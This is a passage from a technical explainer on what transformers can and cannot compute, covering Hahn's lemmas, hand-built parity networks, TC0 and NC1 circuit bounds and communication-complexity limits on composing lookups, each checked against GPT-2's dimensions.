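Each vector in the first layer now depends on only a few bits: the ones its heads can still attend to and the one at its own position. We can therefore drop the first layer and treat its vectors as the inputs to the second. The heads in the second layer choose between vectors instead of bits, but fixing a few more bits is enough to hold a vector at the value that draws a head's attention most strongly. The same argument then removes the second layer, and so on until no layers are left.

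Hahn's first theorem applies to every hard-attention transformer and every share $C$ below 1. If the input is long enough, some restriction leaves at least $Cn$ of the $n$ bits free and makes the output depend on at most $c$ bits. The number $c$ depends on the transformer and on $C$, but not on $n$.

It follows that the transformer cannot compute PARITY. Suppose $c$ is 100 and the restriction leaves 900 bits of a 1,000-bit string free. At least 800 of the free bits have no effect on the output, but flipping any one of them changes the correct answer. The transformer gives the same answer before and after the flip, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

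The theorem allows the feed-forward networks to compute any function, the numbers to have unlimited precision, and the attention scores to depend on the positions in any way, so it also covers a mask like GPT-2's. Only the number of layers and the number of heads at each position must stay the same as the input grows.

The price of this generality is that the theorem gives no information at GPT-2's size, even if we pretend that GPT-2 uses hard attention. When the proof removes a layer with $H$ heads per position, the limit on the number of bits rises from $c$ to

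$$c\,(2^{c}kH + 1)$$

With 25 heads and $k$ set to 1, which is far lower than the proof needs, the limit is 51 bits after one layer and about $3 \times 10^{18}$ after two, far more than the 1,024 tokens that fit in GPT-2's window. The proof could also fix only about two bits per layer if 90% of a full window had to remain free after 48 layers.

### Brackets, and two languages that escape

Hahn's argument for brackets needs an extra step to ensure that the restriction doesn't determine the answer by itself. If the restriction made the first symbol a closing bracket, for example, the string would be badly nested whatever followed, and a network could answer correctly without using the rest of the input.

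To prevent this, Hahn first sets the opening fifth of the string to "(" and the final fifth to ")". In a string of 1,000 brackets, that leaves 600 in the middle. Suppose the theorem's restriction fixes at most 100 of these. Even if all 100 are closing brackets, the 200 opening brackets at the start can match them, so filling the remaining positions can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. The network's output depends on a bounded number of those positions, so for long enough strings it must sometimes be wrong. This holds for one type of bracket, and therefore also for 2DYCK.

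The same method does not work for every language. The language 1* contains the strings with no 0s, and a hard-attention transformer can recognise it with one head that attends to a 0 if there is one, and rejects the string in that case. A restriction can fix this head's output by setting a single bit to 0. The network's answer then no longer depends on the other bits, but it is still correct, because no string containing a 0 is in 1*.

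The language $a^n b^n$ contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. One head finds the last position, which gives the length of the string. Another checks for a b in the first half or an a in the second half, and the network rejects the string if either is present. Again, one misplaced symbol is enough to reject the string. Hahn's method works only for languages where fixing a given share of the symbols cannot determine whether a string belongs to the language.

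According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed in 2024 that hard-attention transformers with a mask recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that need no counting in cycles. The class includes $1^*$ but not PARITY. It also excludes $a^n b^n$, which isn't regular, and Hahn's construction for that language relies on position vectors.

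For brackets, the impossibility depends on unlimited nesting. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that if brackets never nest more than $D$ deep, a hard-attention network with $D+1$ layers can recognise the language, however long the string and however many types of bracket. The network's precision must grow with the logarithm of the string's length. A soft-attention network with two layers can generate such strings. The sentence about the report, the senator and the lobbyist nests three deep, so the hard-attention network would have four layers.

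### How far one symbol can move the output

Soft attention gives every position some weight, so no restriction can make a head ignore a bit completely. Hahn's second result, Lemma 5 in the paper, shows that changing one symbol other than the last moves the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$, written $O(1/n)$.

The proof starts with the attention weights. Suppose the scores in a given transformer always lie between $-A$ and $A$. A position gets the most weight when its own score is $A$ and all the others are $-A$, so no weight can exceed

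$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

For a fixed $A$, this shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

If the symbol at position $i$ changes, only the vector at $i$ is different before the first layer. In the first layer, every other position gives $i$ a weight of at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, so its weighted average moves by $O(1/n)$. The feed-forward network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can enlarge this difference by at most a fixed factor.

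In the second layer, the change can reach a position in two ways. The position can attend to position $i$, where the change is large but the attention weight is $O(1/n)$. It can also attend to the other positions, whose weights may add up to nearly one but whose vectors have each changed by only $O(1/n)$. Both effects are $O(1/n)$. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. The constant grows each time, but the number of layers is fixed, so the final effect is still $O(1/n)$. The last symbol is an exception because its vector reaches the output directly, through the residual stream.

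A recurrent network does not have this limit. If it tracks parity, changing the first bit has as large an effect after a million symbols as after one.

Hahn's written proof has a small gap. It tracks the change in the vectors that a head averages, but not the change in the weights, which also shift when a symbol changes. This shift is $O(1/n)$ too, so the lemma survives. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, include it in a proof for models with a mask, where the bound turns out to be weaker:

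$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant for the given model. The logarithms come from the early positions. Under a mask, position 2 averages only two vectors and position 10 only ten, so a change to the first symbol strongly affects these early positions. Later positions then receive the change from all of them. Qiao and colleagues construct transformers whose sensitivity follows this formula, so the logarithms are necessary in general.

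The extra factor makes little difference for very long inputs, because $n$ eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm. But with 48 layers, $(\ln n)^{47}/n$ keeps rising until $n$ reaches about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ tokens.

### The bound at real sizes

Even for a single head, the bound on the attention weight depends heavily on $A$. The table gives the largest weight that one position can get at two lengths, GPT-2's window and GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens. The last column gives the length beyond which the weight must be below 1%.

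| Limit on scores ($A$) | 1,024 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Below 1% from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.006% | 730 tokens |
| 2 | 5% | 0.04% | 5,400 tokens |
| 3 | 28% | 0.3% | 40,000 tokens |
| 5 | 96% | 15% | 2.2 million tokens |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 48 billion tokens |

A GPT-2 head has to spread its attention widely if its scores lie between −2 and 2, but it can put nearly all its weight on one token anywhere in the window if they range between −5 and 5. The pairwise method for parity relied on a score 20 higher than the rest, which corresponds to $A = 10$, so Lemma 5 does not rule it out at 1,024 tokens.

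GPT-2's design allows large scores. Layer normalisation gives each vector a length of about 40, the square root of 1,600, before a learned rescaling. If the query and key matrices preserved that length, scores could reach $40 \times 40 / 8 = 200$. Trained models also seem to use large scores. Hahn cites studies in which attention often concentrated on one or a few positions, and gives this as a reason for studying hard attention.

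The bound on the whole network is looser still, because the constants multiply from layer to layer. Hahn bounds the change in the final vector by $H^L C^{2L} D/n$, where $D$ is the size of the original change and $C$ is at least 4 even if every score is zero. For 25 heads ($H$), 48 layers ($L$) and 1,024 tokens ($n$), the bound is more than $10^{121}$ times the original change. Hahn wasn't trying to make the constants small, and a more careful proof could give a much tighter bound. But as it stands, the lemma does not rule out anything that fits in GPT-2's window.

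Hahn acknowledged that practical transformers might get around the limits by having many layers and heads relative to the length of ordinary sentences. Without tighter bounds for finite lengths, Hahn wrote, the results need not be conclusive evidence about real systems, and their most immediate value was theoretical.

### Less confident, but not necessarily wrong

Lemma 5 limits a model's cross-entropy, its average loss in bits when predicting the next symbol. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct symbol a probability of 1, and one bit if the probability was 1/2.

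Hahn considers a source of bit strings that can stop only after an even number of 1s. Suppose it stops with probability 10% whenever it can. Changing one bit turns a long prefix with an even number of 1s into one with an odd number, so by Lemma 5 a transformer must predict almost the same chance of stopping after both. The best single prediction is 5%, which gives a cross-entropy about 0.05 bits per symbol higher than tracking parity would. Hahn proved that the transformer's cross-entropy converges to this higher, chance-level value as the prefix grows.

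For 2DYCK the loss comes from closing brackets. When the next symbol after a long prefix closes an open bracket, a single earlier symbol determines whether it should be ")" or "]". Changing that earlier symbol hardly changes the prediction, so the model guesses between the two types and loses a full bit each time. Such prefixes keep occurring at every length, so the model's average loss stays above the best possible by at least a fixed amount.

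The model can still be accurate. Suppose a network gives "even" a probability of 50.01% whenever the number of 1s is even and 49.99% whenever it is odd. Picking the more likely answer will give the right result every time, although the network's cross-entropy is almost as bad as a coin flip's. Lemma 5 allows this because it only requires the two probabilities to move closer together as the string grows.

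Hahn did not claim a bound on accuracy and explained why one would be hard to prove. Proving that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate every logical formula correctly would settle a conjecture about circuits that, Hahn noted, had long been open. Without such a bound, it remained unclear whether a transformer could recognise PARITY perfectly.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, settled the question by choosing a transformer's weights by hand. The transformer has two layers, two heads per layer and vectors of nine numbers, and it recognises PARITY on strings of every length. It adds a special token at position 0 and reads the answer from that token's final vector. The code for position $i$ contains $i/n$, where $n$ is the length including the special token, and a number that is +1 if $i$ is even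 and −1 if $i$ is odd.

The string 10110 has three 1s, and its five symbols plus one extra position make $n = 6$. In the first layer, a head gives all six positions equal weight. It can't count the 1s directly, because attention always averages, but it can compute the share of positions that hold a 1. That share is 3/6 here and $k/n$ in general, where $k$ is the number of 1s.

The feed-forward network then compares $k/n$ with each position's own code, $i/n$. It computes

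$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)\Big]$$

which is $1/n$ when $i = k$ and zero at every other position. The network has now marked position 3, because there are three 1s in the string. It makes no difference which bit is at position 3.

The remaining task is to find out whether the marked position is odd or even, and the position codes already contain that information. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The network subtracts what the second head finds from what the first head finds. The result is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative otherwise. When $n$ is even, its size is

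$$\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. When $n$ is odd, the formula is more complicated but the sign is still right.

With $c = 1$, the network gives "odd" a probability of 51.1% for the string 10110. At $n = 1{,}024$, it gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits. It classified all of them correctly, but its cross-entropy approached one bit per string, as Hahn's lemma predicts.

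The construction therefore satisfies Lemma 5, which shows that the lemma does not imply wrong answers. The construction also does not contradict the hard-attention theorem, because its first head counts by averaging over the whole string, which a head that reads one position cannot do. Hard attention leaves out this averaging, although it seems a reasonable simplification of a head that concentrates on one token. A hard-attention head could also compute $k/n$ if it broke ties by averaging all the positions with the top score instead of picking one.

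### Restoring the confidence

Chiang and Cholak then removed the loss of confidence, using layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It was not in the original definition, but Chiang and Cholak knew of no implementation without it.

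Suppose the $\epsilon$ in layer normalisation is zero, and let $s$ be the network's final score, which is positive for one answer and negative for the other. An added layer turns the final vector into $(s, -s, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Layer normalisation then rescales this vector to a standard size, so its first entry becomes $+\sqrt{d/2}$ or $-\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the width, however small $s$ is. The output layer can multiply this entry by any constant, making the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero at every length. The method works for any transformer of this kind that already recognises its language correctly.

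This time the network violates an assumption of Lemma 5. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that the lemma requires bounded position vectors and Lipschitz-continuous operations at each position. Without $\epsilon$, layer normalisation is not Lipschitz continuous, because it maps scores of one millionth and minus one millionth to opposite extremes.

With a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, layer normalisation can enlarge a small difference by a factor of at most about 316, so Lemma 5 applies again. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the version with this layer normalisation had a lower cross-entropy than the version without it, but it still got worse as the strings grew longer.

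The choice of $\epsilon$ matters only for strings without a maximum length. At 1,024 tokens, the score is about 1.5 millionths, and an output weight of ten million would turn it into near certainty without layer normalisation. Numerical precision is a more practical obstacle. Neighbouring position codes differ by 1/1,024, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit training format, has steps of about 1/256 just below 1, so it would give several neighbouring positions the same code.

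### Looking up the first bit

Lemma 5 also applies to tasks much easier than PARITY. Chiang and Cholak studied FIRST, the set of bit strings that begin with a 1. Changing the first bit changes the answer, so on a long enough string a transformer that meets the lemma's conditions must give the two answers nearly equal probability, even though it only has to look up one bit. The lemma alone is therefore not a good reason to think that transformers cannot compute parity, since the same reasoning would suggest that they cannot read the first word of a text.

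For FIRST, though, the shrinking influence caused a problem in training. Models trained on strings of 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000. If a head gives the first of $n$ positions a score of $c$ and every other position a score of zero, the first position's weight is $e^c/(e^c + n - 1)$. A $c$ large enough to pick out the first position from ten may be too small to pick it out from a thousand.

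To fix this, they multiplied all attention scores by $\log n$. With $c = 1$, the weight on the first position becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which is just over one half at every length. This is another way to avoid Lemma 5, since the scores no longer stay below a fixed $A$. Models with this change reached perfect accuracy on 1,000-bit strings, whatever length they were trained on.

The change also helped modestly with real text. Chiang and Cholak trained English-to-Vietnamese translation models on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Scaling the scores raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made no significant difference.

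### Parity under a mask

GPT-2 could not use Chiang and Cholak's parity network without changes. Every position in that network needs the share of 1s in the whole string, and the position code depends on the string's total length. With GPT-2's mask, an early position has access to neither. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removed the dependence on length by adding a third layer, but every position in its network can still attend to the whole string.

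*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer network that uses soft attention and has no layer normalisation. It works with a mask because only the last position has to gather information from the others, and the mask lets that position read all of them. As in the earlier constructions, the network marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s, then checks whether that position is odd or even.

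Its position codes also grow without limit, which violates the lemma's other condition and lets it stay confident on long strings. One part of the code at position $i$ is $i^{10}$, which is about $10^{30}$ at the end of GPT-2's window. A 32-bit floating-point number can be that large, but the proof relies on relative differences of around $1/n^3$, or one part in a billion at that length. 32-bit arithmetic is probably too coarse to represent those differences, but 64-bit arithmetic should be enough.

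Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer is not enough to compute PARITY at every length. They showed that, on a random string of $n$ bits, only slightly more than about $\sqrt{n}$ of the bits can change a one-layer transformer's answer when flipped one at a time, whereas flipping any of the $n$ bits changes the parity. Together with the two-layer constructions, this makes two the minimum number of layers. A one-layer network could still compute parity if it grew with the string. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that, when a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) processes the output of the attention layer, the number of heads multiplied by the degree of that function has to increase in proportion to the string's length.

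## Proving a limit from depth and from what heads can carry

Two layers are enough to compute PARITY, so finding a real limit on soft attention requires a harder task and a way to prove that no weights can perform it. One method comes from the theory of logic circuits, and it turned the intuition of 2018 and 2019, that a network working in parallel must fail at sequential tasks, into a theorem about depth. Another comes from the theory of communication and measures how many bits attention can move from one part of a text to another.

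### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs yes or no. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the answer. If all the gates at one level work at the same time, the depth is also the running time. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognizing a language requires one circuit for every input length. Theorists usually require a simple program that writes out the circuit for any length.

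The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in constant depth, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC1 the depth may grow as the logarithm of $n$, but each gate has at most two inputs. AC0 lies inside TC0, which lies inside NC1.

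Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that PARITY is outside AC0, but it is easy to compute with majority gates. A majority gate with some extra constant inputs can test whether at least $k$ of the $n$ bits are 1. The string has exactly $k$ 1s if it passes the test for $k$ and fails the one for $k+1$. A circuit can check every even $k$ at once, with an OR gate that outputs 1 if any check succeeds. The circuit needs four levels of gates, whether the input has 10 bits or 10 million.

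### Building a layer out of gates

A proof that transformers belong to one of these classes replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Suppose the network processes $n$ tokens and stores every number in at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits. A function of that few bits has a truth table whose size is polynomial in $n$. With 1,024 tokens, for example, $\log_2 n$ is 10, so the table for a function of 30 bits has $2^{30} = n^3$ rows. One AND gate per row and an OR gate to combine the results can compute any such function in constant depth. These functions include products, exponentials and division, as well as the feed-forward network at each position if its width is fixed.

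Computing the attention average requires adding $n$ numbers, which is too many for a truth table. Kolaitis and Sengupta identify this as the step that requires majority gates. The gates can count the 1s in each binary column of the $n$ numbers, much as they do in the parity circuit, and a few more levels of gates combine the column totals.

One layer therefore takes a constant number of levels, and 48 layers take 48 times as many, however long the text is. Stacking the layers' circuits gives a constant-depth circuit for the whole network, so everything the network computes in one pass is in TC0. The same holds with a mask like GPT-2's, because the circuit can leave out the later positions.

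Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a TC0 bound for transformers whose precision grows as $\log n$. Chiang published another proof of the TC0 bound in 2025. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that makes it practical to train these models at enormous scale also restricts what they can compute in one pass.

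Hao, Angluin and Frank used the same layer-by-layer method in 2022 for hard attention, where there is no average to compute. The circuit compares all pairs of scores at once, and an AND gate for each position checks that its score is higher than all the others, so AC0 is enough. The method works even with unlimited precision, because only a limited number of different vectors can occur. After one layer, the vector at a position depends on its own token and the tokens its heads read.

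For a model of GPT-2's size, this argument involves enormous circuits. With 25 heads per layer, a vector can depend on 26 positions after one layer, 676 after two, and the whole window after three. Over 48 layers, the exponent in the circuit's size reaches $26^{48}$, about $8 \times 10^{67}$. The size still counts as polynomial because the exponent is constant, but the bound doesn't exclude any function of a 1,024-token text.

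### What the assumptions decide

The table follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of August 2026. All the results are for a single pass, without intermediate text.

| Attention | Bits per number | Class that contains everything the network recognises | Can the network reach the whole class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position per head | Any number | AC0 | No |
| Soft, or hard with averaging over ties | Constant | AC0 | Essentially yes, if the width may grow as a power of $n$ |
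| Soft, or hard with averaging over ties | Grows as $\log n$ | TC0 | Essentially yes, if the width may grow as a power of $n$ |

The top row gives a second proof that hard attention cannot recognise PARITY, and this proof does not need Hahn's restrictions. In the bottom row, the circuit argument does not rule out soft attention recognising PARITY or 2DYCK, because both are in TC0.

GPT-2 stores its numbers with the same number of bits whatever the length of the text, like the model in the middle row. But fixed precision hardly matters at 1,024 tokens, so within its window GPT-2 behaves more like the model in the bottom row. The middle row's limit therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 cannot compute PARITY on texts that fit in its window.

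### The same idea with memory instead of depth

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou reached a looser bound with a simpler argument. They asked how much working memory a program needs to compute a transformer's output, given unlimited time.

To compute a vector in the first layer, the program loops over the positions and keeps a running sum, using a few counters and partial results, each about $\log n$ bits long. The second layer uses the vectors of the first, and storing them all would take too much memory, so the program recomputes each one when needed. Later layers work the same way. The total memory stays within a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits, although for GPT-2 the nested loops would take about $1{,}024^{48}$ steps, or $10^{144}$.

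L is the class of problems that programs can solve in this much memory, and NL is the class they can solve if they may also make lucky guesses. One problem in NL is deciding whether a route leads from one point in a network to another, the task on which the Universal Transformer with learned halting failed. A guessing program needs to remember only its current point, since it can guess each next step. Nobody knows how to solve the problem in so little memory without guessing.

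If L and NL are different, as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the route problem on networks of every size. Peng and colleagues derive similar results for several kinds of logic problem and for evaluating a circuit from its description. Some of these results depend on the conjecture that L differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers cannot accurately solve linear equalities if that conjecture is true.

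These results apply only to inputs above some unknown size. Peng and colleagues note that logarithmic memory is still enough for tasks that chain fewer than about $\log n$ steps, and $\log_2 n$ is 10 for a full GPT-2 window.

### Tracking five objects

The TC0 bound is tighter than the memory bound, so it can rule out easier tasks. Suppose five books stand on a shelf in places 1 to 5. Each token describes a rearrangement, such as "swap the books in places 2 and 4", and the task is to work out where every book ends up. A recurrent network can do this for a list of any length, because it needs to store only the current arrangement, which is one of 120.

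The task is in NC1 because pairwise combination needs only about $\log_2 n$ levels. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the task is also NC1-complete, which means that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five objects. So if TC0 circuits could track the books, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

The translation is worth following, because it explains why shuffling books is as hard as evaluating logical formulas. It uses two moves:

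| Book starts in place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After move A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| After move B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After A, then B, then A undone, then B undone | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The full sequence moves every book. If we leave out B and its undoing, A and its undoing cancel, and every book returns to where it started. The same happens if we leave out A and its undoing. Now suppose we include A and its undoing only when a bit $x$ is 1, and B and its undoing only when a bit $y$ is 1. The books end up in new places only if $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so the four moves work as an AND gate.

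A NOT gate needs no extra moves, because we can merge it into the last move of a sequence. The combined sequence sends the five books around a single cycle, as A and B do, so once we renumber the places, it can replace A or B in a longer sequence. Each further level of AND gates multiplies the length by four, so five levels take 1,024 moves. A circuit with $k$ levels takes $4^k$ moves, which is only $n^2$ when $k$ is $\log_2 n$.

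With four books the method fails, because the third level of nesting always puts every book back in its original place. *Topology inside NC$^1$* (2026) cites the known general result that any regular language lies in ACC0 unless it is NC1-complete. ACC0 is a subclass of TC0 whose circuits can count in cycles of a fixed length. So any task that a machine with a fixed set of states can perform is either within TC0, as PARITY is, or as hard as tracking five books.

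If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five books through arbitrarily long lists of moves. People had expected this kind of limit from parallel processing, and it applies to a simple task that a program, or a person with a pencil, can do one move at a time.

This still doesn't limit GPT-2 within its window. We can write a rearrangement as a five-by-five grid of 0s and 1s that shows which place leads to which. Its 25 entries fit in the 64 numbers a head works with, and combining two grids takes about 125 of the 6,400 inner units in the feed-forward network. If each move is one token, the pairwise method handles 1,024 moves in ten layers, as it does for parity, so suitable weights exist.

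### The unproved step

The exclusion depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, and nobody has proved that they are. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was unknown whether TC0 equals even P, which contains NC1. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), posted in November, still lists the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open.

AI systems did make progress on related questions that autumn. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper that improved the known lower bounds for three-level circuits, four decades after Johan Håstad's classic result. But those circuits have no majority gates, so the result concerns AC0.

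According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found another lower bound in an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices. A circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive constant $a$, whatever its depth. This was the first bound of its kind to grow faster than the input. It cannot separate TC0 from NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can check for duplicates by comparing every pair in parallel.

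Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, explain how far the known bounds for TC0 were from being useful. The best ones show that certain problems need about

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}$$

wires in a circuit of depth $d$, where $c$ is a constant greater than 1. If $c$ were 2, the bound for ten levels would be $n^{1.001}$, barely more than one wire per input. Simulating a single attention layer already takes around $n^2$ wires, since every position may attend to every other. A bound that rules out only circuits with fewer wires than this can't rule out anything for a transformer.

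### A conjecture that turned out to be false

Another group of results concerns how long attention takes to compute, not which functions it can compute. These results depended on a conjecture that has since failed. The time standard attention takes grows as $n^2$, and many researchers have looked for something faster.

Alman and Song proved in 2023 that how fast attention can be approximated depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. If these numbers stay well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time. If they can reach a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, every sufficiently accurate algorithm takes close to $n^2$ steps, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Roughly, SETH is the conjecture that when a logical formula can have long clauses, no method of deciding whether some setting of its $m$ variables makes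 it true is much faster than trying all $2^m$ settings.

In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is weaker than SETH and concerns formulas whose clauses have three variables. ETH requires the running time to grow exponentially in $n$. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcasts about the Topic* that the OpenAI model's algorithm takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ steps. This grows more slowly than any exponential in $n$. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

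Alman and Song proved that fast attention is impossible if SETH is true. Since SETH has been refuted, their proof no longer gives any reason to believe that fast attention is impossible. The refutation doesn't supply a fast algorithm, so quadratic time may still be necessary, but proving this now requires a different argument.

The refutation of ETH shows the risk of relying on conjectures, although it has no direct bearing on TC0 and NC1. Hundreds of studies had relied on ETH, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), but Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted it for years. Anyone who states a conditional limit should therefore name the conjecture it depends on, so that readers can check whether that conjecture has been refuted.

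### How much one layer can deliver

The communication argument does not depend on a conjecture. Peng and colleagues begin with a question that language models had got wrong. The prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, and the model has to answer when Frédéric's father was born. This takes two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first.

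A single attention layer has trouble with this because it computes all its queries before it moves any information. A head can use "Frédéric" to find "Nicolas", but the same layer can't then use "Nicolas" as a query. The layer could still succeed if attention delivered enough information about everyone's birthday for the feed-forward network to pick out the right one. The proof shows that, with enough people, this is more information than the heads can carry.

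In general, the prompt lists two functions, $g$ (each person's father) and $f$ (each person's birthday), and asks for $f(g(x))$. Each function has $n$ possible inputs and $n$ possible outputs. Peng and colleagues imagine three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know $x$. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

Grace can send $g(x)$. Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message has to work for whichever entry Xavier needs. There are $n^n$ possible tables for $f$, and telling them all apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. With four people and four dates, for example, there are 256 tables, which takes 8 bits. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages, so at least two tables must share a message. Those two tables differ in some entry, and if Xavier needs that entry, he will be wrong for one of them.

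Peng and colleagues then show that one attention layer amounts to a conversation of this kind. A head's output is a weighted average, which we can split by who supplied the tokens:

$$y = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

Here $F$ is the sum of Faye's value vectors multiplied by their unnormalised weights, and $F'$ is the sum of those weights. The other letters stand for the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's tokens. If a head's output has $d$ numbers, Faye sends $d$ numbers for $F$ and one for $F'$, each with $p$ bits. For $H$ heads, this comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits. Xavier can add up the parts, divide, and do everything else that the layer does at his position. The layer must therefore fail at composition whenever

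$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

If the left side is larger by $R$ bits, the layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, averaged over all functions and queries. This lower bound is at most one third for any $n$.

### One GPT-2 layer

This bound has explicit numbers in it, so we can apply it to one layer of GPT-2. The theorem calls $d$ the embedding dimension, which suggests GPT-2's width of 1,600, but the paper's definitions and proof use $d$ for the output of a single head, which is 64 numbers. Taking the wrong one makes the heads' capacity about 25 times too large. If each number has 32 bits, the capacity is

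$$25 \times 65 \times 32 = 52{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The theorem then applies once $n$ reaches about 4,300. Even if each entry in the two tables took only one token, the prompt would have 8,600 tokens, more than eight times GPT-2's window.

A full window fits at most 511 entries per table, so describing $f$ takes about 4,600 bits, less than a tenth of what the heads can carry. Even with 16-bit numbers, the heads can carry 26,000 bits. The theorem would rule out a layer of this shape within the window only if the layer stored its numbers in two bits each.

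Peng and colleagues note that Grace's table adds almost no difficulty, so a simpler task makes better use of the window. The prompt lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", and the model must answer at the last token. With one layer, the query at the last token cannot depend on the earlier token "Einstein", so attention again has to deliver the whole table. The window now has room for about 1,020 entries, or 10,200 bits, which the heads can still carry.

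The result would be different in a longer window. GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens could hold two tables of 64,000 entries, and $f$ alone would take about a million bits. One layer with GPT-2's dimensions would get at least 31% of the answers wrong, however well it was trained.

A real layer probably fails much sooner than the theorem requires, because the proof lets Faye encode her table as cleverly as she likes, while an attention head can only send weighted sums. Peng and colleagues say that lower bounds often greatly overestimate what a system can do for this reason. They suggest studying communication between people whose computing ability is also limited.

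### Several layers under a mask

A model with two layers can answer the question about Chopin's father. One layer finds the name, and the next uses it to find the date. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for two layers, and for some time no one had a replacement, partly because of the obstacle in circuit theory that Hahn had pointed out.

Chen and colleagues got around this obstacle by using the mask, which prevents a model like GPT-2 from sending information from later tokens to earlier ones. This restriction makes it easier to prove results about such a model. They also confirmed that the obstacle is real for encoders, which are transformers without a mask. Their theorem was the first limit on multi-layer transformers that did not rely on an unproved conjecture, as Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) note in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*.

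The pairwise method can shorten a long chain of lookups, so length alone does not make the task hard enough. While the last token is still looking up $f_1(x)$, tokens elsewhere can combine $f_2$ with $f_3$. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues put the functions in reverse order, with the one needed last at the beginning of the text. They also gave most of the lookups an extra input that appears only at the end.

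Suppose a prompt lists each company's director for each year, then lists each person's employer, and ends by asking who was the director of Anna's employer in 2019. The entry "Anna works at Shell" comes after the list of directors, so its tokens can retrieve Shell's entries from that list. But the year appears only in the question, and the mask prevents those tokens from attending to it. They would have to collect Shell's directors for every year, and if the list covers enough years, the heads cannot carry them all.

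The proof again treats the model as a conversation, in which each person holds one part of the text and each layer is one round. Each person receives messages from everyone who holds an earlier part, and the length of a message depends on how many tokens its receiver holds. People keep no information from those who hold later parts, just as earlier tokens cannot store information from later tokens.

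After each round, Chen and colleagues keep a large set of possible versions of the earlier functions that all produce the same messages. The messages are short compared with the functions, so many versions remain. The difficult part is keeping enough of them through every round while leaving enough possible values for the next lookup. After the last round, two of the remaining versions have different correct answers but have produced the same messages, so the model must be wrong on one of them.

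For $L$ layers, the theorem states that a model cannot compose $L$ functions in this way if

$$H d p \;\le\; n^{2^{-4L}}$$
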